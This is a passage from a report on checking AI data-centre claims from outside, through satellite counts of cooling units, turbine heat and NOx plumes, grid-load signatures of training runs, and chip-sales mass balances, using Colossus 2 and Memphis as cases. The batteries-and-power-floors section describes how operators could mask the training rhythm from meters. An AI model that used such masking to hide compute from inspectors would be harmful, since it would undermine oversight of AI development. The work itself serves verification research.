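| 15 June 2026 | 430 + 400 = 830 | 946 |

The match between the two columns therefore confirms nothing. The images still provide the dates and a rough check on the totals. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines that supply the site about 900 MW. Both figures are lower than the 946 MW Epoch AI lists, but the differences are well within the method's error. A month earlier, Cleanview had counted an estimated 59 turbines in satellite images and put their capacity at about 1.3 GW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that would support about 930 MW of IT power if every turbine ran.

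SpaceX also published a total that doesn't depend on interpreting images. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), dated 1 June, puts the combined compute power of Colossus and Colossus 2 at about 1.0 GW. The older site probably accounts for about 300 MW, which leaves about 700 MW for Colossus 2. More than four months after Musk's post, his own company was not claiming a gigawatt of servers for Colossus 2 alone. The filing deserves more trust than a post on X because investors can sue over false statements in it.

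When the site passed a gigawatt depends on whether the claim refers to total facility power or IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, total facility power was about 0.7 GW on 6 April and 1.3 GW on 15 June, so it passed a gigawatt between those dates. Epoch AI's January forecast that this would happen in May looks about right, and its November forecast of February was at least five weeks too early. Musk's announcement was between 11 weeks and five months early. IT power was still slightly below a gigawatt in mid-June. Epoch AI now expects it to reach 1.5 GW in February 2027, ten months after the date Musk gave for 1.5 GW.

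### Checking substations in Memphis and steel in Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists compared images of two other sites with official statements. Its report isn't a fully independent test of Epoch AI's method, because the author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database.

One of the sites was Colossus 1. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a Google Earth image marking two substations, an existing one that could supply 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A later image shows a third substation of about the same size as the planned one, from which the Federation of American Scientists infers another 150 MW. This matches the utility's announcement in May 2025 that it expected to supply 150 MW more that autumn, for a total of 300 MW. The inference was possible only because the utility had labelled a substation of similar size.

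Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment there ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW, which is consistent with the published 300 MW but also with 250 or 400 MW. Epoch's current figure of 340 MW of IT power is higher than the utility's supply, which is possible because xAI also runs gas turbines at the site.

The other site was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, a data center company, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground there on a 100 MW data center with 20 halls. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a new perimeter, so this claim was accurate. On 21 April 2025 the company announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows bare earth where the eastern part of the building would stand, with the foundations still unfinished.

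Later images count against the company's claim, even allowing for those 18 days. Pictures from 28 May and 10 June show foundation work in progress, with what look like concrete slabs being laid over a dark base layer. The steel frame was only nearing completion on 22 August, four months after the announcement. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

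Khazna's claim about its Ajman data center could be checked directly in a photograph, without estimating megawatts from fans. The same images also cast doubt on the company's schedule. In October 2024 Khazna promised that the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it had moved the date for the first phase alone to December 2026, and in November 2025 the roof was still under construction.

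## Telling from heat, plumes and activity whether a site is running

Counting cooling units gives an estimate of a site's capacity, but a site built for 100 MW may be full, half empty or switched off. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) defines a data center's utilization as the average share of its total electrical capacity that it draws over a year. A 100 MW site that averages 60 MW has a utilization of 60%. The U in the European Commission's formula for training compute is instead the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that they achieve. The two can differ because a chip waiting for data still draws power.

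Analysts have more practice estimating utilization from outside in other industries, where they can often check their estimates against meters.

### Coal plants and steel mills

Many coal plants cool the steam that drives their turbines in towers that give off a white plume of water vapour, which tends to grow as the plant generates more. In 2018 the London think tank Carbon Tracker used satellite images and machine learning to estimate how much China's coal plants were running, according to its *40% of China’s coal power stations are losing money*. China doesn't publish a year's figures until the following year, according to Quartz's *Satellite images show coal power plants are likely to be bad business*.

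Carbon Tracker tested its method in places where data on plants' use is public, and reported that it was 91% accurate in the United States and 92% in the EU. The announcement doesn't define accuracy, which matters because most large coal plants run most of the time. For *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet* (2020), Couture, O'Connor and colleagues collected images of plants with known generation. The plant was running in 82% of the images, so a model that always answered "on" would have been right for that share of them.

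Couture and colleagues therefore scored their models with mean average precision, which gives equal weight to "on" and "off". Guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. From a single Sentinel-2 image, their best model scored 0.81 on plants with cooling towers. Other plants have no vapour plume because they discharge warm water into a river or the sea, so the models could use only the heat and a little smoke. The best score on these plants was 0.63, not much better than guessing, although the team also had far fewer of them to train on. The models often classified running plants as off in warm or dry weather, when the vapour doesn't condense into a visible plume.

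Climate TRACE, the coalition behind that project, later tried to estimate how hard each plant was running. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* reports two sets of tests on plants outside the training data. In one, the typical error for a single image was 22 to 27 percentage points of the plant's capacity. In the other, it was 39 to 52 points, and the estimates were 30 to 41 points too low on average, so a plant running at 80% might appear to be running at 45%. Averaging a month of images reduces the random errors but not the bias. The satellites also pass at about 11 am, so the estimates can be wrong for plants whose daily schedules differ from those of the mostly American and European plants in the training data.

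The method works only for plants with a visible vapour plume. According to *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025), these are 4% of the world's plants, though they emit about 43% of the carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels for power. For the rest, Climate TRACE multiplies each plant's capacity by the average utilization for its country and fuel, so an idle plant gets the same utilization as a busy one of the same fuel in the same country.

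Climate TRACE also uses satellite images to estimate emissions from iron and steel mills. Furnaces and molten metal are hot enough to stand out in infrared images, so a hot spot that disappears suggests a furnace has stopped. The spot's brightness is a poorer guide to how much steel the mill makes, because it also depends on how much hot metal is exposed when the satellite passes.

### Nitrogen dioxide from power stations

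Burning fuel at high temperatures produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of pollutants that includes nitrogen dioxide. They last only hours in the air, so a plume of them must come from something that burned fuel recently and nearby.

Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated NOx emissions with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour in daylight. Its pixels are 2 by 4.5 km, so a single image rarely shows a clear plume. The team rotated two weeks of cloud-free images to align the wind direction, then averaged them. They subtracted the background, multiplied the nitrogen dioxide across the plume by the wind speed, and converted the result to NOx using a standard ratio.

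The team checked its satellite estimates against continuous smokestack measurements of NOx at seven US power plants. The estimates correlated with the stack readings (0.77) but were too low by a factor of 1.78 ± 0.14, so the team multiplies them by 1.78. A two-week estimate still has an error of about 200 kg an hour, so the method suits only large emitters.

Even with an exact NOx figure, an analyst can't calculate how much electricity a plant generated without knowing how much NOx it emits per kilowatt-hour. A catalyst in the exhaust can remove most of the NOx while the plant generates as much as before. Carbon dioxide is a better guide, because a plant without capture equipment releases it in proportion to the fuel it burns. In *Quantifying Global Power Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions With Imaging Spectroscopy*, estimates from plume images of 17 US coal and gas plants differed from stack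 measurements by 21% on average.

### What a thermal camera sees of a data center

A data center on grid power has no smokestack, so analysts look for its waste heat. A thermal camera measures infrared radiation from surfaces, such as the roof and the casings of the cooling units. It doesn't detect the chips or measure the temperature of the air the fans blow out.

The US government's Landsat satellites provide free thermal images with 100-metre pixels every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study of urban heat. One pixel covers a hectare, which may include a row of chillers, part of a roof and a car park. The British company SatVu sells images with 3.5-metre pixels, small enough to tell large cooling units apart. Its HotSat-2 satellite can take images by day or night.

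SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that such images show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, and can be used to check whether an operator's claimed capacity fits the heat. The article's example is a bitcoin mine in Texas. SatVu is selling the service to investors, and the article doesn't compare the images with meter readings. It also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", but clouds block infrared.

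The claim about starting dates is plausible, because a building that gives off 100 MW of heat should look very different from an empty one. But heat doesn't prove that the chips are running. Before the servers arrive, builders commonly test the cooling system with large electric heaters, and from above this could look like a running data center.

### From temperature to megawatts

Estimating the load is much harder than spotting a start. For a site cooled by air, the heat removed is:

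Heat = air flow × 1,200 joules per cubic metre per °C × temperature rise

If the exhaust is 10 °C warmer than the surrounding air and the fans move 8,300 cubic metres a second, the site is giving off 100 MW of heat. If half the servers are idle and the fans move half as much air, the exhaust is still 10 °C warmer, but the site is giving off 50 MW. A thermal image doesn't show fan speed, so an analyst who has only the temperature can't tell these cases apart.

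Judging activity from heat is even harder at sites with cooling towers, because most of the heat leaves in evaporated water. On a hot, dry day the air from a tower can be cooler than the air around it. Weather also affects heat readings at air-cooled sites. Sunshine heats the roof, wind cools it, and in winter an operator may switch off the chillers' compressors and cool with outside air.

The measured surface temperature also has errors. Surfaces differ in emissivity, which is how efficiently they give off infrared. With an instrument like Landsat's, if an analyst assumes an emissivity of 0.95 when the real one is 0.90, a surface at 37 °C will look about 4 °C too cold, not counting the infrared it reflects. Water vapour in the air also absorbs some of the infrared. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that satellites measuring sea temperature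 correct for this by comparing two long-wave infrared channels, and that HotSat-2 lacks these channels because it uses shorter wavelengths. Comparing two identical chillers in the same image avoids most of these problems, so a thermal image is better evidence of which units are on than of how many megawatts of heat they remove.

Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 comparing load estimates from thermal images with a data center's metered load. A useful test would resemble the controlled methane releases. It would use images from every season of several sites with known loads, and analysts would submit their estimates before seeing the meter readings.

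### Warmer air downwind

Between June and October 2025, researchers at Arizona State University drove cars with fast temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four data center sites around Phoenix, with capacities from 36 to 169 MW. According to the university's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), the air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and up to 2.2 °C warmer at times. The sensors could detect the difference up to about half a kilometre away. Air left the cooling equipment 8 to 14 °C warmer than its surroundings.

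The team wanted to know how the heat affects neighbourhoods, and its findings on that question are disputed. The Uptime Institute, a data center industry body, says waste heat is currently a minimal contributor to local warming. Estimating a site's load also requires the depth of the warm layer, but measurements from a car give only the temperature near the ground. For example, a hypothetical layer of air 500 metres wide, 0.8 °C warmer than its surroundings and moving at 3 metres a second would carry 72 MW of heat if it were 50 metres deep and 144 MW if it were 100 metres deep. Drones or weather balloons could measure the depth, but someone would have to fly them close to the site.

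### The turbines in Memphis

Thermal images have been most useful where a data center generates its own electricity. xAI began installing gas turbines at its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, in 2024 because it couldn't get enough power from the grid. The utility's meter didn't record this behind-the-meter power. In January 2025 the company applied for an air permit for 15 turbines.

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents community groups and later sued the company, hired a plane to photograph the site. Its *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* reports 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW. Days later the mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 of them were running. SELC flew a thermal camera over the site on 24 April 2025, and its timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, reports that more than 30 were running. Gas Outlook's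 *xAI data centre emits plumes of pollution, new video shows* reports 33.

SELC had an interest in the result, but the images are strong evidence. A running gas turbine's exhaust is several hundred degrees, so it is far easier to tell a running turbine from a cold one than to estimate a chiller's load. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, which might account for one or two of the 33, but hardly for 18. The flight took place some days after the mayor spoke, so xAI could have started more turbines in between. In that case the mayor's statement could have been correct, but the impression that the other 20 were spare would still be wrong. xAI didn't reply to Gas Outlook's questions.

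The images are much weaker evidence about computing. At full output, 15 average turbines would generate about 180 MW and 33 about 400 MW, but turbines are also hot at part load. Some of the electricity went to cooling. The images also could not show whether the chips were training Grok, xAI's chatbot, responding to its users or sitting idle.

In early May the local chamber of commerce said that the turbines were "being demobilized" as the site connected to the grid. An environmental group filmed the site with a gas-detecting camera on 13 May and recorded large plumes. A retired Texas regulator who reviewed the footage for Gas Outlook called them significant. In June SELC gave notice that the NAACP intended to sue. xAI then removed the turbines for which it had not sought a permit, 20 of them according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The new grid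 connection probably made removing them easier, so the images and the legal threat may not fully explain the removal.

On 2 July 2025 the county approved the other 15 and maintained that temporary turbines needed no permit. SELC appealed. xAI said it was following all local and federal rules and called the appeal "politically driven", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025). In December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot.

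### The same dispute across the state line

By then xAI was running turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply Colossus 2. In late January 2026 the news organisation Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the plant. Its *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were operating without a permit, and that public records showed 18 had run at some point since November. Some of the 18 could have been off during the flight, so the two counts are compatible. EPA had just restated that such turbines need permits, but Mississippi's regulator disagreed because the turbines stood on trailers and so counted as mobile under state law.

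The NAACP sued xAI in April. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the data center "a matter of paramount national security", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own request, which argued in part that the turbines were mobile. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she had not yet decided whether to order the turbines off while the case continues. She also has not decided whether the company must pay penalties. The state regulator says her ruling doesn't bind it, and on 30 November the federal government asked to appeal, according to Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

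The number of turbines had meanwhile grown to 69, only 14 of which had catalysts. Gauld and colleagues tracked the growth from space with the TEMPO method and first detected a plume in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg of NOx an hour. Emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kg an hour after February 2026, about 19 times the rate implied by the state's March permit for 41 permanent turbines. This doesn't show that xAI broke that permit, because the permanent turbines were late and temporary ones were running in their place.

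Emissions also lagged behind the turbine capacity that xAI had installed, which suggests that some turbines were idle. Some would have been spare even with every chip busy, because by August the turbines could generate nearly 1.8 GW, while Epoch AI's figures imply that the whole site needed about 1.3 GW at its peak in June.

Gauld's team also estimated that the turbines without catalysts emit 0.93 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. Dividing the measured emissions by this figure can't show how much electricity the turbines generated, because the team obtained 0.93 by dividing those same emissions by the turbines' full capacity, about 930 MW on average, as if they had never stopped. If they really ran at 60% of capacity, the figure would be about 1.55. An independent measurement of the turbines' exhaust or gas consumption would remove the need for this assumption.

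xAI said in August 2026 that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. At the emission rate in the March permit, about 47 kg an hour, TEMPO would no longer detect the plume. The turbines could then supply as much electricity as before, and a thermal camera would still find them hot.

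## Reading AI training in electricity load

A thermal image can show that a data center is running, but not whether its chips are training a model. Electricity use is a better clue, because a large training run makes a site's load rise and fall in a regular pattern that serving users doesn't normally produce.

### Thousands of chips in step

In each iteration of training, every chip processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange results and update the model, and none can start the next iteration until the exchange is finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that chips draw close to their maximum power while computing and can drop close to idle power during the exchange.

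Suppose 100,000 chips each draw 700 watts while computing and 500 while waiting. The drop of about 30% is the one that Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use in their model of a training run, based on published measurements. Because the chips wait together, the site's load swings by 20 MW about once a second. If each chip swung by 200 watts at its own random moments, most of the ups and downs would cancel. The total would then typically vary by about:

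200 W × √100,000 = 63 kilowatts

That is some 300 times less than when the chips move in step.

Choukse and colleagues recorded the power draw of a large training job on Nvidia H100 servers and found that its swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. In some jobs a cycle takes tens of seconds. They put the swings of large jobs at tens or hundreds of megawatts. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives the same range for Oracle's cloud, but the wording is so similar that the figure may not come from a separate measurement.

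Larger changes in load are less frequent. The load jumps when a training run starts. It falls when the run ends, when the chips pause to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, or when a hardware failure stops the whole job. In *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Fortune, 2026), Drew Baglino, whose company makes equipment for managing these fluctuations, says that a 1 GW site may use 1.5 GW for a split second. Chips exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds at a time, but Choukse and colleagues say that the power supplies in each rack usually keep these peaks from reaching the rest of the site. A 50% spike across a whole site is therefore probably rare.

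Chips that serve users work in smaller groups than training chips and handle requests as they arrive, so *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers* (2026) predicts smaller fluctuations in their load. Their load rises in the morning and falls at night with user demand, although it varies less for a service with customers in many time zones. The load from a training run cycles much faster and is about as high at 3 am as at noon.

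### Who can measure the swings

The operator's meters can record the swings in detail, but the utility often has much coarser data. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Averaging over those intervals hides a one-second cycle, so a training run shows up only as a high, steady load.

Control rooms also receive substation telemetry, known as SCADA, typically every few seconds. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes using it to find large training jobs, including jobs that run across several campuses. The campuses may be connected to different substations, but their loads rise and fall with the same training iterations. If the loads at two distant sites kept moving together, it would be hard to explain as coincidence.

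Sensors elsewhere on the network can also detect large oscillations. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026) describes an oscillation of 14.7–14.8 cycles a second that Dominion, a Virginia utility, observed for about two hours. It came from an area with many data centers, and analysts tracked its development with precisely timed grid sensors called synchrophasors. The owner of one facility then confirmed that the cause was the input stage of its backup power units, not training. Air stations had similarly placed the CFC-11 emissions in two provinces without identifying a factory.

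### Sudden drops and new reporting rules

Grid operators have mostly recorded a different problem, data centers suddenly disconnecting from the grid. When the voltage dips, a data center's protection equipment may disconnect it or switch it to backup power, and many sites can do this at once. In July 2024, about 1.5 GW of data center load in Northern Virginia went offline within seconds, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that in 2026 data centers dropped 3 GW within seconds from the grid of PJM, the largest US grid operator. This was probably the 22 July incident that, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, PJM cited in November when it proposed rules for keeping data centers connected.

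The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the US and Canadian grids, has analyzed numerous losses of this kind in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022. NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies had not predicted them. The sites must have been drawing at least as much power as the size of the drop. But a bank's data center and a training cluster would disconnect in the same way, so a drop doesn't show what the chips were computing.

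On 4 May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its most serious level. Cuthrell (2026), in *NERC warns AI data centers threaten grid reliability*, writes that it followed significant oscillations and events in which more than 1,000 MW dropped off within seconds. The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists what grid planners should collect from each large computing site:

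- the lowest and highest consumption it expects, by season
- the share of its power that goes to computers rather than cooling
- how fast its load can rise and fall
- any generation on site
- what the site is for, such as AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, with percentages if it has several uses

Planners should also review a site again if its owner converts it to a very different use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. NERC wants transmission companies to install recorders that run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution during disturbances. A site's answer about its use is a self-report, which a recorder owned by the transmission company could help check. But the alert isn't binding. Companies had to tell NERC by 3 August how they were responding, but they face no penalty for taking no action.

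Regulators are preparing binding rules for large computing sites. NERC plans to register sites of 20 MW or more, and its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) would subject them to its reliability standards. In October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a PJM registry of loads of 50 MW or more, listing each site's location, power supply and schedule for increasing its load, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent FERC further proposals in November. Texas is already implementing rules that require large computing sites to stay connected through grid disturbances, according to Bell (2026) in *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers*.

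### Telling training from other work

Researchers have tried to recognize training from power data measured on the chip, on its supply cable and at the meter for the whole site.

| Where | Readings a second | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters built into the chip | 1 | Real chips | 98.2% accuracy |
| Clamp around one chip's supply cables | 10 million | 930 recordings from a real chip | 97% accuracy |
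| Meter for a whole facility | 20 | Simulated | At least 96% of training runs found, with 1% false alarms |

The operator's own software reads the chip counters and could report false values, a weakness that emissions inventories share. A probe clamped around the power cables avoids this. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put one around the cables that feed a single Nvidia H200. They made five-second recordings of 17 open language models during training and inference, and of 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work, and they tested it on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power, absent during inference, when the optimizer updated the model's parameters.

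The 97% figure comes from one chip in a laboratory. To use the method in a data center, an inspector would need physical access to the hardware and would probably have to monitor it continuously. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement to check an operator's declaration, working from recordings in which training episodes are hidden inside declared inference.

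A facility meter is much easier to install, but it records the sum of all the chips. Kimpson and colleagues therefore looked for the rhythm of the training iterations in this total. Their method cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second slices and calculates how strong each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second is in each slice. It then looks for a frequency that stays strong from one slice to the next. It has to allow this frequency to drift, because overheating chips or congested network links change the length of an iteration. With a drift of 0.4 cycles a second, the method found all of the runs, while a simpler test for a fixed frequency found only 23%.

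The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second and a training iteration also takes about a second, each reading covers a whole cycle, so the high and low parts cancel. Detection fell to 32% in that case. The recorders that NERC wants would probably be fast enough, but utilities' 5- to 15-minute averages are far too slow.

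At a false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, a site that wasn't training would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by combining the evidence from successive windows. Their combined test gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

All of these facility figures come from a model, because operators don't publish power recordings of whole sites. Published measurements support the training part of the model, but nobody has checked the inference part against real traces. The 96% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the accuracy a meter could achieve with an operator who isn't hiding anything, rather than a measured result.

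The method detects a regular cycle in electricity load, which work other than training can also produce. Running a model over a large set of documents in bulk can create a similar cycle, and so can servers that only process users' prompts. On a single Nvidia A100, the chip's power controller produced a cycle that repeated 0.31–0.45 times per second whenever the load varied. An inspector could list the known false signals at each site, but would need access to the hardware to do so. Both teams also tested ways to disguise training, and found that most either fail or make training considerably more expensive.

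### Batteries and power floors

An operator may remove much of the signal without meaning to hide anything, because the power swings can damage the grid. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida whose output swung by about 200 MW set off oscillations that stopped only when the unit went out of service. Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronized part of a training load can be much larger. Some utilities therefore limit how fast a site's load may change and how strongly it may oscillate, especially between about 0.1 and 20 Hz, a range that includes the swings from training.

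Operators can smooth the load in several ways. Software can give the chips meaningless calculations whenever their activity drops. This wastes energy, and it slowed training by less than 5% in a test by Choukse and colleagues. Nvidia's GB200 chips can keep their power above a set floor, which raised energy use by 10.5% in a simulation with the floor at 90% of maximum power. Batteries waste much less energy because they charge while the chips wait and discharge while the chips compute. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10-kilowatt prototype for a server rack that smooths the load without changing the training software.

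A power floor hides only part of the signal. In the example of 100,000 chips, a floor of 630 watts per chip would reduce the swing from 20 MW to 7 MW. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site whose electrical equipment suppressed a narrow band of frequencies near the training rhythm. Removing half of the signal in that band lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points, but removing at least 90% of it at 1.0–1.2 cycles a second cut the rate to between 45% and 63%.

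Batteries could remove the rhythm almost completely, because each dip involves little energy. If the 20 MW dip lasts 0.3 seconds, the missing energy is:

20 MW × 0.3 s = 6 megajoules, or 1.7 kilowatt-hours

Covering the end of a run is much harder. Replacing the chips' full 70 MW for one hour would take 70,000 kilowatt-hours, about 40,000 times as much. Choukse and colleagues think storage for such rare events may not be worth the cost. The start and end of a run should therefore still appear in the utility's slow data, even at a site with batteries, but so would a shutdown for repairs.

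A data center that uses batteries to flatten its electricity load goes on training exactly as before, whereas a factory that captures all of its waste gas stops polluting. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in step with the training. Either meter would work, but the operator would have to allow it inside the site.

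### Power that bypasses the utility's meter

The utility may have no data for a site that generates its own electricity. Cleanview reports that in May 2026 xAI's Colossus 2 had no utility power and ran entirely on its turbines in Southaven. One of the largest AI sites in the world was missing from utility load data, although its heat and nitrogen oxides could be measured from outside. NERC's draft threshold applies to sites connected to the grid at 60 kilovolts, so a fully separate site would probably not have to register.

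Grid data can also mislead when a site gets only part of its power from the grid. Besides its 300 MW of grid power, Colossus 1 has about 198 MW of turbines and 119 Tesla battery units that can deliver roughly 120 MW, by Cleanview's estimate. If the site used 400 MW with every turbine running, the utility's meter would show about 200 MW. The batteries could also smooth fluctuations in that remaining grid load.

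### Shared sites and private readings

Many sites do several kinds of work at once. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) modelled clusters that run queued batch jobs alongside inference. The batch jobs filled capacity that users left idle, which made the total load steadier, although fast changes remained. A flat load around the clock is therefore weak evidence of training.

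Mixed workloads are less of a problem for a fast meter, because Kimpson and colleagues' method still found every simulated run when the main job made up only a fifth of the load. But the detected rhythm doesn't show the run's size or whose model is being trained. According to Cleanview, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent capacity at both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month, so even a perfectly clear training signal there would not show whether xAI or Anthropic was training.

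*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes power meters among the sensors that could check whether a site's declared computing adds up to its total. It lists predicting the power signature of a given job on a given cluster as an unsolved problem. Without that prediction, an inspector can tell that a reading looks like training but not whether it matches the run the company declared.

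Few people can examine the readings. NERC protects confidential information it receives in response to its alert and gives FERC only an anonymised report. The alert asks transmission companies to share recorder data with grid planners and reliability bodies to help investigate disturbances. Anyone else who wanted to use the data to check an AI company's claims would need the company's consent or a legal power to demand it.

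## Finding data centers that nobody declared

Counting chillers or metering a site works only once somebody knows where the site is. The CFC-11 case suggests starting the search for undeclared data centers with a global total. Scientists knew that the world's air contained too much of the gas before they knew where it was coming from. AI computing has a rough equivalent of that total, because only a handful of companies sell the chips and analysts can estimate how many they sell.

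### Chips sold and chips located

The counterpart of the atmospheric mass balance is a subtraction:

Unlocated capacity = capacity sold − capacity located

Epoch AI estimates how much AI computing capacity has been sold and how much is at sites it has located, both in H100-equivalents. The sales estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The located capacity is the total for the sites in Epoch AI's database. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) compares the two as of 31 March 2026, counting only chips sold by the end of 2025 to allow three months for installation. Chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents, of which 5.2 million (26%) were running at sites Epoch AI had found and 15 million were unlocated.

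As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The corresponding interval for the unlocated share is 21% to 70%.

The estimate of Epoch AI's coverage depends heavily on the assumed delay between a chip's sale and its use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If that growth is steady, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold. If chips took six months to go into service instead of three, the total in use would be a fifth smaller, and coverage would be 58% instead of 46%. The same growth would quickly make any list of sites outdated. If Epoch AI located no new capacity for a year, its coverage would fall from 46% to about 18%.

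Air stations measure CFC-11 without relying on the factories, but the chip total depends on what chipmakers tell their investors, so it would miss any chips made and sold in secret. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider such secret production infeasible for now, because a factory for advanced AI chips is too big and complex to build covertly.

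### Why one estimate is 15% and the other 46%

Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had identified the sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 15% was already out of date, and it is a share of the world's AI computing capacity rather than of chips. The 20.2 million are H100-equivalents, a unit in which each newer chip counts as more than one. The 110,000 processors in the first phase of Colossus 2, for example, count as about 280,000.

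The 15% seems to come from the launch of the database in November 2025, when Epoch AI had located about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 sites in the United States, out of roughly 15 million that chipmakers had delivered. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly reported it as a share of delivered computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten appear to have combined this older share with a newer total, of which Epoch AI had located 26%.

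Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that coverage reached 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and the database now lists 99 sites. Part of the rise since November 2025 comes from a change in definition, because the first figure was a share of all delivered chips and the later ones are a share of only the chips in use. Allowing three months between delivery and use, the first figure would have been about 20%. The rest of the rise comes from a wider search and the opening of very large new sites.

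### Unlocated chips mostly have known owners

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Even if all of those last 4.5 million were at unlocated sites, at least 10.5 million of the 15 million unlocated in March belonged to identified companies. Outsiders did not know which buildings held them, but that is very different from a secret program. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million with no known owner.

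Much of the gap comes from how Epoch AI selects sites. It looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so it would usually miss H100s that a company installed in an older building. It acknowledges that it is missing many sites under 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of computing capacity. Most of its sites are in the United States. In China, it has published estimates for Huawei's site at Horinger (81,000 H100-equivalents) and Alibaba's at Zhangbei (about 130,000). Together they account for about a fifth of the capacity it attributed to China at the end of 2025.

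Some large sites were missing only because nobody had looked. Epoch AI's analysts found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about while searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center.

Developers keep projects quiet for commercial reasons. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes projects that operate for as long as possible under opaque holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Cleanview still found more than 500 planned sites in the United States, so this secrecy seems to delay discovery more than prevent it. But its list of sites can't show how many it missed.

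### How small a site can be before it blends in

Koopmanschap and Barten compared data centers of three sizes with ordinary commercial buildings, using US government statistics on cooling equipment.

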